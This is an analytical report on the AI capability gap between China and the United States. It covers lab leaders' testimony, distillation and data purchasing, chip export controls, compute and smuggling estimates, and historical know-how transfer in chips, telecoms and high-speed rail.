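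Tang told the same audience that "our gap might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their best models closed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) translates him more mildly, as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". Tang, Zhipu's founder, had reason to sound confident because the company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong. But his pessimism may have supported his suggestion that the government could give researchers more room to innovate. He offered no measurement of the gap, and general measures do not clearly show it growing.

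Zhang Chi was blunter in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. He said "the gap is getting larger, very sadly", and that he did not find Chinese models useful for his own coding. He had left ByteDance for a university, so he had little to gain from saying this. When the host asked whether American labs had some ingenuity that ByteDance lacked, he said the difference was mostly engineering and scale. He repeated a rumour that Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six.

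### Short of chips

Every lab leader who discussed chips complained of a shortage. Liang said in 2024 that bans on shipping advanced chips were the problem for DeepSeek, and that money never had been. Lin estimated that American companies have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and its rivals put much of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet existing commitments.

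A shortage gives a trailing lab an excuse, and complaints about export controls could help Chinese companies argue for relaxing them. But they also give Washington evidence that the controls are working, which is not in a Chinese lab's interest. Zhang Chi, who no longer had a company to defend, confirmed that Seed kept its fastest chips for the most important teams and that others, such as his mathematics team, used the weaker H20. He was less reliable about the rest of the company. He said ByteDance did not train models on Chinese-made chips, but Zhu says ByteDance pretrained its open Seed-OSS models on them.

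Lin also saw an advantage in having fewer chips. He thought American labs wasted compute on training runs that produced nothing useful, while Chinese labs had to design their algorithms and computing systems together to save it.

If Lin's ratio is right, the formula used earlier would put China 10 to 20 months behind from compute alone, which is longer than most measures of the lag. Either he overstated the ratio, or Chinese labs make up part of the difference by borrowing.

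### Borrowing from other Chinese labs

Some of that borrowing is between Chinese labs. DeepSeek adapted Hyper-Connections, a ByteDance design, for V4. Zhu said the design had made ByteDance's own mixture-of-experts models converge 1.8 times faster in training.

A more sweeping account comes from the anonymous lab staff quoted by AI Proem, who described how Chinese labs catch up with each new American model:

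1. DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and anyone may download it.
2. Other Chinese labs build on it instead of paying for all of their own pretraining research. One person said that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.
3. An American lab pays a data supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled examples, with a promise that the supplier won't resell them for one or two months.
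4. When the promise expires, Chinese labs such as Zhipu and MiniMax buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million.
5. They use it in post-training, sometimes after distilling the American model, and aim for 80–90% of the capability at a fifth to a tenth of the price.

If the exclusive period lasts one or two months and training takes another three, the Chinese model comes out four or five months after the American one. That would fit the measured lags without any spying or leaked algorithms. But the choice of examples in the data can still reveal which tasks an American lab thinks are worth training on, and the lab cannot prevent this by vetting its own staff, because the supplier also has the data.

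There are good reasons not to rely on this account. AI Proem did not verify it, and no purchase records support the prices. One reader asked why Zhipu's and Moonshot's models score higher than DeepSeek's if both companies just wait for DeepSeek. Post-training could explain this, but Moonshot also does large-scale pretraining of its own. According to Nvidia's description of Kimi K2.5, cited by AI Proem, Moonshot trained the model on about 15 trillion further tokens, starting from its own Kimi K2 base model. Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but that helps much less than starting from DeepSeek's weights.

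### Distillation as a shortcut

Current and former ByteDance staff have been unusually open about Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models, though they mostly describe companies other than ByteDance. AI Under Heaven quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that labs short of chips and good data distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast".

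ByteDance says its Seed AI team won't rely on distillation. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told the team in July 2026 that the company should "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) cautions that the remark did not amount to a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

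Zhu gave two reasons in December. He expects American models to do more of their thinking in a form nobody can read, which would make their outputs less valuable to copy. He also said that distilled data hides a lab's own mistakes, because scores jump when a team adds it in post-training and the team can no longer tell whether its pretraining was good.

Fear of US sanctions could be another reason for ByteDance's ban, a motive The Information reported, according to AI Under Heaven. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over distillation that same July. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relays a Chinese report that the ban dates from 2023, long before the threat, and that the company rejected researchers' proposal to add answers from closed American models to Seed's training data. If the date is right, the threat didn't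 cause the policy, though it may explain why ByteDance now discusses it publicly.

Some ByteDance employees think the company's refusal to use distillation is one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese labs, according to World Journal's *AI競爭白熱化 張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*. If they are right, distillation helps the labs that use it a good deal, but employees of a trailing lab have a motive to believe this. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues, by contrast, that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation to be the whole explanation.

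### Why labs publish, and which are holding back

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and earns respect for it, and that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He thought a closed model gave only temporary protection in a fast-changing field, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost", he said, so he saw a team that kept learning as DeepSeek's lasting advantage.

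Lin's reasons were more practical. Alibaba released a small experimental model because a junior colleague pointed out that students without much compute could use it to finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a size that suited their devices. Outside users also found faults the Qwen team had missed. For example, its image editor shifted the whole picture slightly when it removed a person.

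Developers also have commercial reasons to release their models. Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* argues that releasing a model is an established way for a trailing company to catch up and weaken the leader's advantage. It adds that Chinese universities and companies are closely linked, so the academic habit of publishing carries over to companies. Competition also encourages openness. Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

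By April 2026, though, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Yao's remarks suggest a commercial reason. He said business customers, especially American ones, will pay much more for the strongest model than for the second best, and a company that gives its strongest model away has trouble charging that premium. ByteDance already keeps almost all its language models closed, according to World Journal. The shift is partial, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in July. If it spreads, Chinese labs will learn less from each other, and American labs will lose free access to Chinese methods.

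### What the testimony implies about American secrets

ByteDance's experience is the most telling evidence that American labs' secrets were not flowing freely to China. Zhang Chi said that ByteDance's Seed department believed in December 2024 that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Then DeepSeek released R1, and the whole department turned to building a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had announced o1. ByteDance was rich and had recruited aggressively from American labs, so if their secrets were spreading, it should have been among the first to benefit.

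Two years later, Zhu still said that American labs knew more about making synthetic training data. He relayed industry guesses that they pretrain on close to 200 trillion tokens, that at least half of these may be synthetic, and that getting 100 trillion good ones might require generating 1,000 trillion. Zhu was a head of post-training speaking to prospective recruits, so he had no obvious reason to say that competitors knew more than he did unless it was true. His admission is evidence against a complete leak and shows that American labs still have methods worth protecting.

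None of this rules out a leak to DeepSeek alone. Its founder, Liang, gave both interviews before OpenAI announced o1, so he said nothing in them about how DeepSeek built R1.

Yao's account fits rediscovery best, since he says Chinese teams need only to know that something works. But he also concedes Aschenbrenner's point that Chinese labs seldom make the first breakthrough.

When the summit's moderator asked what China would need to lead, no one in ChinaTalk's abridged translation mentioned training on the outputs of American models, though the documents described in The Straits Times show that Chinese developers do this. The moderator also did not ask Yao which of OpenAI's methods he had brought to Tencent, and a confidentiality agreement would probably have kept him from answering.

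## Chip controls and the value of efficient algorithms

Export controls could make American secrets more valuable to China, because a lab that cannot get enough chips benefits from methods that make each chip do more. Whether they do depends mostly on who else has the method and how much compute a lab would need to find it on its own.

### When a gain narrows the gap

The ratio of two labs' effective compute is the ratio of their compute multiplied by the ratio of their algorithmic efficiency. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute, a Chinese lab has 10, and both use the same methods until somebody finds a new one.

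| Who gains | American effective compute | Chinese effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 10× |
| Both labs, threefold | 300 | 30 | 10× |
| Only the American lab, threefold | 300 | 10 | 30× |
| Only the Chinese lab, threefold | 100 | 30 | 3.3× |
| Both, but 3-fold in small training runs and 1.5-fold in large ones | 150 | 30 | 5× |
| Both, but 1.5-fold in small runs and 3-fold in large ones | 300 | 15 | 20× |

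Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab and a method that makes training three times as efficient, which gives it a thirtyfold advantage in effective compute. If the Chinese lab steals the method, the gap falls to tenfold. Stealing more methods cannot normally bring the gap below the ratio of compute, because the American lab already has them. To narrow it further, the Chinese lab would need a method that the American lab lacks, or one that helps less in large training runs.

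A better filter for training text could be worth more to a lab with less compute. A lab that can train on only a tenth of the available text gains a lot by choosing the best tenth, while a lab that can use nearly all of it gains much less. The transformer is worth more to a lab with more compute, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. A Chinese lab gives up any private advantage from a method when it publishes it, as DeepSeek usually does.

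The ratio matters less if the concern is whether a lab can reach some fixed level of ability. Suppose a model needs 30 units of effective compute before it can break into a company's network unaided. A threefold gain takes the Chinese lab from 10 units to 30, even if the American lab gains as much and stays ten times ahead.

### Wider access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. Over time, the access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance a given budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders train far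 better models.

In their model, the largest spender reaches a new capability first. A mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the largest spender has reached newer ones. The leader loses this advantage when performance hits a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps much. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a small edge can bring most of the reward.

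A stolen method speeds up access even if the American lead stays large, so it should matter to people worried that Chinese hackers will get a particular ability. Those worried about which country has the strongest AI should instead care about the size of the lead.

Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone benefits from every improvement, then drop the assumption. They write that as leading labs stop publishing, advances spread "only through leaks or parallel innovation", and mainly through staff who change employers. Secrecy therefore adds to the leader's advantage in their model, but they did not measure by how much, because the model's curves are only illustrations.

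### Why Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can replace chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied the same logic to real companies, asking whether a lab with a tenth of the compute could catch up by inventing methods faster or copying them. It guesses that distillation could narrow the gap several-fold.

Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips can help a lab invent. A lab with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and it loses less from a failed run than a lab training much larger models does. But a lab with more chips can run more experiments. Copying also works in both directions, because American labs read Chinese papers, download Chinese models and hire from poorer labs.

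Economic research suggests that such spillovers have a modest effect. Epoch AI cites a paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI concedes that market value is not directly comparable with the ability of AI models.

Its more direct evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend heavily on experiments. This counts against the idea that Chinese labs rely entirely on American recipes, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from copying, because the two companies might have spent even more without it. A lab that copies a method may also need experiments to adapt it to its own chips and data.

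Epoch AI thinks a tenfold compute gap is probably too large to overcome, though a rare breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might do it. Aschenbrenner had that kind of breakthrough in mind, and he expected American labs to make it. If an American lab made one and a Chinese lab stole it, the Chinese lab would still have a tenth of the American lab's compute.

### How much compute a discovery takes

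If new methods come only from large experiments, chip controls slow Chinese invention and make copying more attractive. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, tested that premise in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each method's original paper.

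The total compute used to develop a method was often small. Google's researchers developed the transformer with about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, about an eighty-thousandth of the compute that later went into DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute because they produce the same mathematical result faster, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test.

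Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

This seems to contradict Epoch AI, but Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. His totals leave out failed attempts, secret methods, post-training (which includes reinforcement learning), and most of the later work needed to show that a method still works in a very large model. Several methods on his list date from 2016 to 2019, when even leading labs trained small models.

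The requirements also grew quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a significant amount of compute. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, which would run for about five weeks at a third of their peak speed. A lab that tested 100 ideas of that size at once would need 100,000 H100s. That is about 4% of recent estimates of all the compute available to China, which is manageable for the country but a very large amount for a single lab.

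The two findings are consistent if coming up with ideas takes little compute but learning which ones work at scale takes a lot. A chip shortage would then leave Chinese researchers with plenty of ideas but make them slower to choose between them. Leaked results from large American experiments would be especially useful to them, since they could skip that testing.

### Whether controls force Chinese labs to invent

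Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that chip scarcity in China "likely incentivized" many of the methods now shaping those models.

DeepSeek's work gives this argument some support. Its engineers worked around the slow links on the H800, and it later optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI guesses that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and ByteDance's Doubao Pro, were inefficient for their size, which suggests that labs with plenty of compute may take less care to save it.

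But the H800 work mostly recovered performance that Nvidia had removed to comply with the controls, so it reduced the damage without giving China a lead. Writing software for Ascend chips is similar, since it is work needed to replace Nvidia's chips.

Multi-head latent attention and GRPO are better evidence of invention, since they save memory or compute on any chip. However, American labs also want to save compute, and Google researchers, who faced no export controls, had already published ways to shrink the key-value cache that multi-head latent attention compresses. Barnett credits DeepSeek with five of the 17 pretraining methods he catalogued for V3, but warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

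Hugging Face's evidence is a correlation, and Chinese labs would probably have published more over these years even without the controls, as they gained experience. Liang Wenfeng called the chip bans DeepSeek's main problem, so he probably didn't think they helped. The controls probably steered Chinese research towards saving memory and communication. There is no good evidence that they increased the total amount of invention, and they reduced the number of experiments labs could run.

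### The compute gap at the end of 2026

To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak computing speed.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents made in 2026 | Supply of memory |
| Nvidia H20s | About 220,000 H100-equivalents before the April 2025 ban | Small |
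| Nvidia H200s | Several companies received about 10,000 each in 2026 | Beijing's permission |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | How much smuggling nobody detected |
| Rented overseas data centres | No reliable separate count | Effect of a new American rule |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting supply, including estimated use of Western cloud services. A second estimate, based on the work China's AI companies do, is 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

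That is roughly a sevenfold gap. By the formula in earlier sections, it would produce a lag of just under nine months, slightly longer than most measured lags. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would struggle to buy as many chips as the Americans even without the controls.

#### Chinese and legally imported chips

The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI estimates in its report on Huawei that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Most of Nvidia's chips are far faster, so its total output amounts to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's best chip of 2026 does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years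 behind until 2030.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, and that with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said the company cannot meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report.

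ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arguing that China already had enough compute for frontier AI and could link four or ten times as many weaker chips. Huawei does build larger linked systems than Nvidia. But linking weaker chips requires many of them, and Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Huang also had a commercial interest in persuading Washington that the controls were pointless.

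American policy can change the compute gap quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if China could buy the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Washington did not allow B30A sales but did permit exports of the older H200.

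In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 exports case by case. It capped sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and importers of eligible chips bound for China had to pay a 25% tariff. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped selling them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

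Beijing was the larger obstacle. It wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors and was apparently willing to give up a lot of compute for that. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so by that measure those chips would equal more than two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

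#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, though the courts have not yet tested most of the claims. In one case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment.

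Epoch AI scaled up the alleged cases to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. As a check, it used reporting on how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each one handles, which gave 700,000. The first estimate assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

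#### Rented data centres

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips legally by renting them in other countries. American officials had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, a little over a third as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Companies already selling such access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according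 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so much of the effect may not appear until February 2027.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, that much money would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is about equal to China's total compute. Some of the lost sales would probably be to other customers, because the rules also tightened exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. But the forecast suggests that renting had become one of the main ways Chinese companies expected to get more compute.

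### What a stolen method is worth under chip controls

Chip controls probably increase the number of months a stolen method saves, because they slow the growth in compute that could make up for not having the method. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's effective compute and wants to match the American lab's present level. Its efficiency triples each year through published research and its own work, and it could steal a method that would triple its efficiency again.

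| Yearly growth in the Chinese lab's compute | Wait without the stolen method | Wait with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 10 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Twofold | 15 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| None | 25 months | 13 months | 12 months |

China is probably closest to the twofold case. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output, plus smuggling at the 2025 rate of about 480,000 a year, would add around 70%. This estimate excludes rented chips, legal imports and other Chinese chipmakers. A lab can also temporarily increase the size of its training runs faster than its total compute by using a larger share of its chips for each run.

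Controls also lengthen the search for a method. In the earlier example, a secret was worth five months when a rival needed one month to rediscover it and three to train a model. If controls halve the rival's compute and both stages depend entirely on it, the search takes two months and training takes six. A thief also has to wait for the longer training run, so only the extra month of search adds to the secret's value, which rises to six months.

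Chip controls would make some stolen methods less valuable. A recipe that helps only in very large runs is of little use to a lab without enough chips for them, and software written for Nvidia's newest machines may not work well on Huawei's. The methods that gain most in value take a lot of compute to discover but little to use, such as a reliable rule for choosing training data or a list of promising ideas that failed at scale.

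Controls also limit how far stolen methods can take China. If American labs keep seven times as much compute as Chinese labs, a Chinese lab that steals every American method will still have about a seventh of an American lab's effective compute, unless it also invents something the Americans lack.

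## How China acquired know-how in chips, telecoms and high-speed rail

The AI industry is too young to show how a lead built on know-how usually ends. Chinese companies have chased foreign leaders for much longer in chip-making, telecoms equipment and high-speed rail. Lawsuits, contracts and patents in those industries also give a better record of what the companies bought, took and worked out for themselves.

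### Semiconductors

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, each with its own settings. Two companies can buy the same machines and get very different results, because tuning the sequence takes years of practice. Each generation of the process has a name, such as 0.18 micron or 7 nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology.

#### SMIC and TSMC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest contract chipmaker, started in Shanghai in 2000. It took much of its early know-how from the industry leader, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In a suit filed in December 2003, TSMC accused SMIC of hiring more than 100 of its employees and asking them for TSMC's secrets, according to Tech Monitor. TSMC claimed that SMIC expected recruits to bring "presents" of new technology, and cited a witness who estimated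 that SMIC had copied 90% of TSMC's 0.18-micron process for logic chips. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million over six years, but the deal gave it no licence to TSMC's trade secrets (Sandburg, 2005).

TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006, accusing it of copying stolen documents "word for word" and even "typographical error for typographical error" (LexisNexis, *TSMC v. SMIC*). Nobody has published errors like these for an AI training method. In 2007 a California court found a significant probability that SMIC was still using TSMC's information in its 0.13-micron and newer processes, according to TSMC (2007). Two years later a jury sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 alleged misappropriations (Liu, 2009, *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court*).

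The companies then settled. SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid, according to TSMC (2009), and gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to SMIC (2009). SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned the same day. Taiwan Today reported that SMIC had lost $800 million over seven years.

The copying probably helped SMIC to start production quickly, but it didn't bring SMIC level with TSMC. In later generations the lag stayed at about four years:

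| Process generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | By 2022 | Up to 4 years |

The dates come from the companies' own announcements, except for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified in a bitcoin-mining chip.

SMIC reached the last two generations under Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who joined it in 2017. He had earlier moved to Samsung, and TSMC won a Taiwanese court order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By his own account, SMIC went from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years under him. TSMC could sue over documents and delay one job move, but it could not permanently keep his experience from its rivals.

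State money also helped. China's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The home market grew more valuable to SMIC after 2020, when American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC and left it needing a Chinese supplier. But money was not enough without experience. A project in Wuhan with a planned budget of more than 100 billion yuan collapsed in 2020 without producing a chip.

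#### Two memory makers

Fujian Jinhua and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) both set out in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers, though neither had its own manufacturing process.

Jinhua, a state-owned company, paid another Taiwanese chipmaker, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), to develop one. The contract provided about $300 million worth of equipment and $400 million for the technology, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2018 American prosecutors charged both companies with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron, the largest American memory maker, alleging that engineers who had left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC brought the secrets with them.

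UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 and agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help prosecute Jinhua, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. It admitted one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, and the department dropped the charges of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to UMC. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury. She ruled that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets case*. Jinhua's acquittal shows that a company can pay for a process that contains stolen material without anyone proving that it took part in the theft.

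The acquittal came too late to help Jinhua much, because the Commerce Department had barred American companies from supplying it more than five years earlier. Without American equipment and service engineers, its plans for mass production had stalled.

CXMT bought the rights to patents and technical files from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It also hired experienced engineers from abroad and began production in 2019. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the alleged transfer of Samsung's process to CXMT. They said one of the ten had copied out hundreds of steps by hand. If that is true, blocking downloads and USB drives would not have prevented the leak. In early 2025 TechInsights estimated that CXMT was about three years behind the leading memory makers.

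#### Why lithography has held out

Lithography is the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the resulting light onto the wafer. ASML spent about 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

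ASML has suffered thefts too. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen lithography software, and a court later awarded ASML $845 million. ASML has since warned that a related company in Beijing might be selling products based on the stolen work. But software is only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components from thousands of suppliers, and a company that knows what a mirror must do may still lack the skill to polish it.

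Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. It produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The engineers probably saved China years of work, but the prototype still came about six years after ASML's machines entered mass production. Secrecy therefore explains only part of ASML's lead, and its suppliers and the export ban probably explain more.

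### Telecoms equipment

In the early 1980s China imported its telephone exchanges, the machines that connect calls. The government offered foreign makers access to its market in return for technology. The best-known result was Shanghai Bell, a joint venture formed in 1984 with a Belgian company. In a 2005 article in *Research Policy*, the economists Qing Mu and Keun Lee traced how know-how spread from it to a state research consortium, which developed China's first large digital exchange in 1991, and then to Huawei. They also credited government promotion and the division of the market, in which foreign companies concentrated on the big cities and left the countryside to Chinese ones.

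Huawei began in 1987 by reselling telephone exchanges from Hong Kong and had its own large digital exchange by the mid-1990s. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank offered a $10 billion credit line, mostly for Huawei's customers abroad, and in 2009 it raised the line to $30 billion.

#### Cisco and Nortel

Cisco, the American leader in routers (the machines that direct internet traffic), sued Huawei in Texas in January 2003. It said Huawei had copied its software, including the bugs, and passages from its manuals. Huawei admitted that its routers contained some Cisco code, which it removed. The case ended in July 2004, after Huawei changed its products. The copying probably saved Huawei some time in one product line. But Huawei kept selling routers after removing the code, so it cannot have been essential.

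The intrusion at Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, was far larger and harder to interpret. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that hackers who appeared to be in China had used passwords stolen from seven executives, including the chief executive, to read the company's files for almost a decade, taking technical papers, research reports and business plans. Brian Shields, who led Nortel's internal investigation, blames the hacking for the company's collapse in 2009, but Nortel had also been through an accounting scandal and the crash in telecoms spending after 2000. Nobody has shown publicly who received the files, and Huawei denies any involvement.

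The evidence on hiring is clearer. Bloomberg reported that Huawei hired about 20 Nortel scientists who had worked on the foundations of 5G. Wen Tong, a senior Nortel researcher, joined in 2009 and later led much of Huawei's wireless research. Nortel was bankrupt, so better computer security there would not have kept him from leaving.

#### Research spending and 5G patents

Huawei also spent heavily on its own research. In 2024 it put 179.7 billion yuan (about $25 billion), a fifth of its revenue, into research and development. It also pays to use other companies' inventions, and in 2019 it said it had paid more than $6 billion in royalties since 2001, most of it to American companies.

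By 2021 Huawei held about 15% of the patent families that companies had declared essential to 5G, the largest share of any company, according to the patent analytics firm IPlytics. Companies make these declarations themselves and nobody checks most of them, so the count overstates how many are essential. But copying cannot explain such a large portfolio, because a patent requires something new.

One of Huawei's best-known contributions to 5G came from published research. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, introduced polar codes, a new way of correcting errors in transmitted data, in a 2009 paper that was equally available to Ericsson and Qualcomm. Huawei spent years turning polar codes into practical technology, and in 2016 the international standards body adopted them for part of 5G.

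Huawei passed Sweden's Ericsson in 2012 to become the largest telecoms equipment maker, 25 years after it was founded.

### High-speed rail

China's railway ministry got its high-speed rail technology with the sellers' consent. Between 2004 and 2006 it ordered trains from Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada, and made technology transfer a condition of the orders. According to Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, the contracts typically included blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training for engineers, and joint design of a version suited to Chinese conditions. The Kawasaki contract covered 60 trains and a technology transfer worth 600 million yuan.

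The sellers withheld the design principles and the data behind them, so the Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why". They had to work out the reasons themselves before they could change the designs. The ministry assigned this work to subsidiaries of the two state-owned train makers, which collaborated with universities. After three years, the ministry's former chief engineer declared that China had mastered the core technologies. He was judging his own ministry's programme, but the later trains partly support his claim.

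In 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed to develop trains for 350 kilometres an hour, with state funding for universities and national laboratories. Spain had already ordered a Siemens train designed for that speed, so Lin and colleagues overstate the advance when they call it a significant breakthrough because, by their account, the imported technology was limited to 250. The CRH380A, a faster train with more Chinese design work, entered service in 2010. Kawasaki complained that the CRH380A was derived from its own train but did not sue. The Fuxing, built to Chinese technical standards, followed in 2017. Catching up took six to 13 years, depending on whether the CRH380A or the Fuxing counts as the end point.

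China had some experience with fast trains, including an experimental one that reached 321 kilometres an hour in 2002. Its railways were severely overcrowded, which guaranteed demand, and a single ministry did all the buying. The 2006 national science plan listed high-speed rail among the technologies to promote, and companies that owned their technology got preference in government contracts, according to China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track*.

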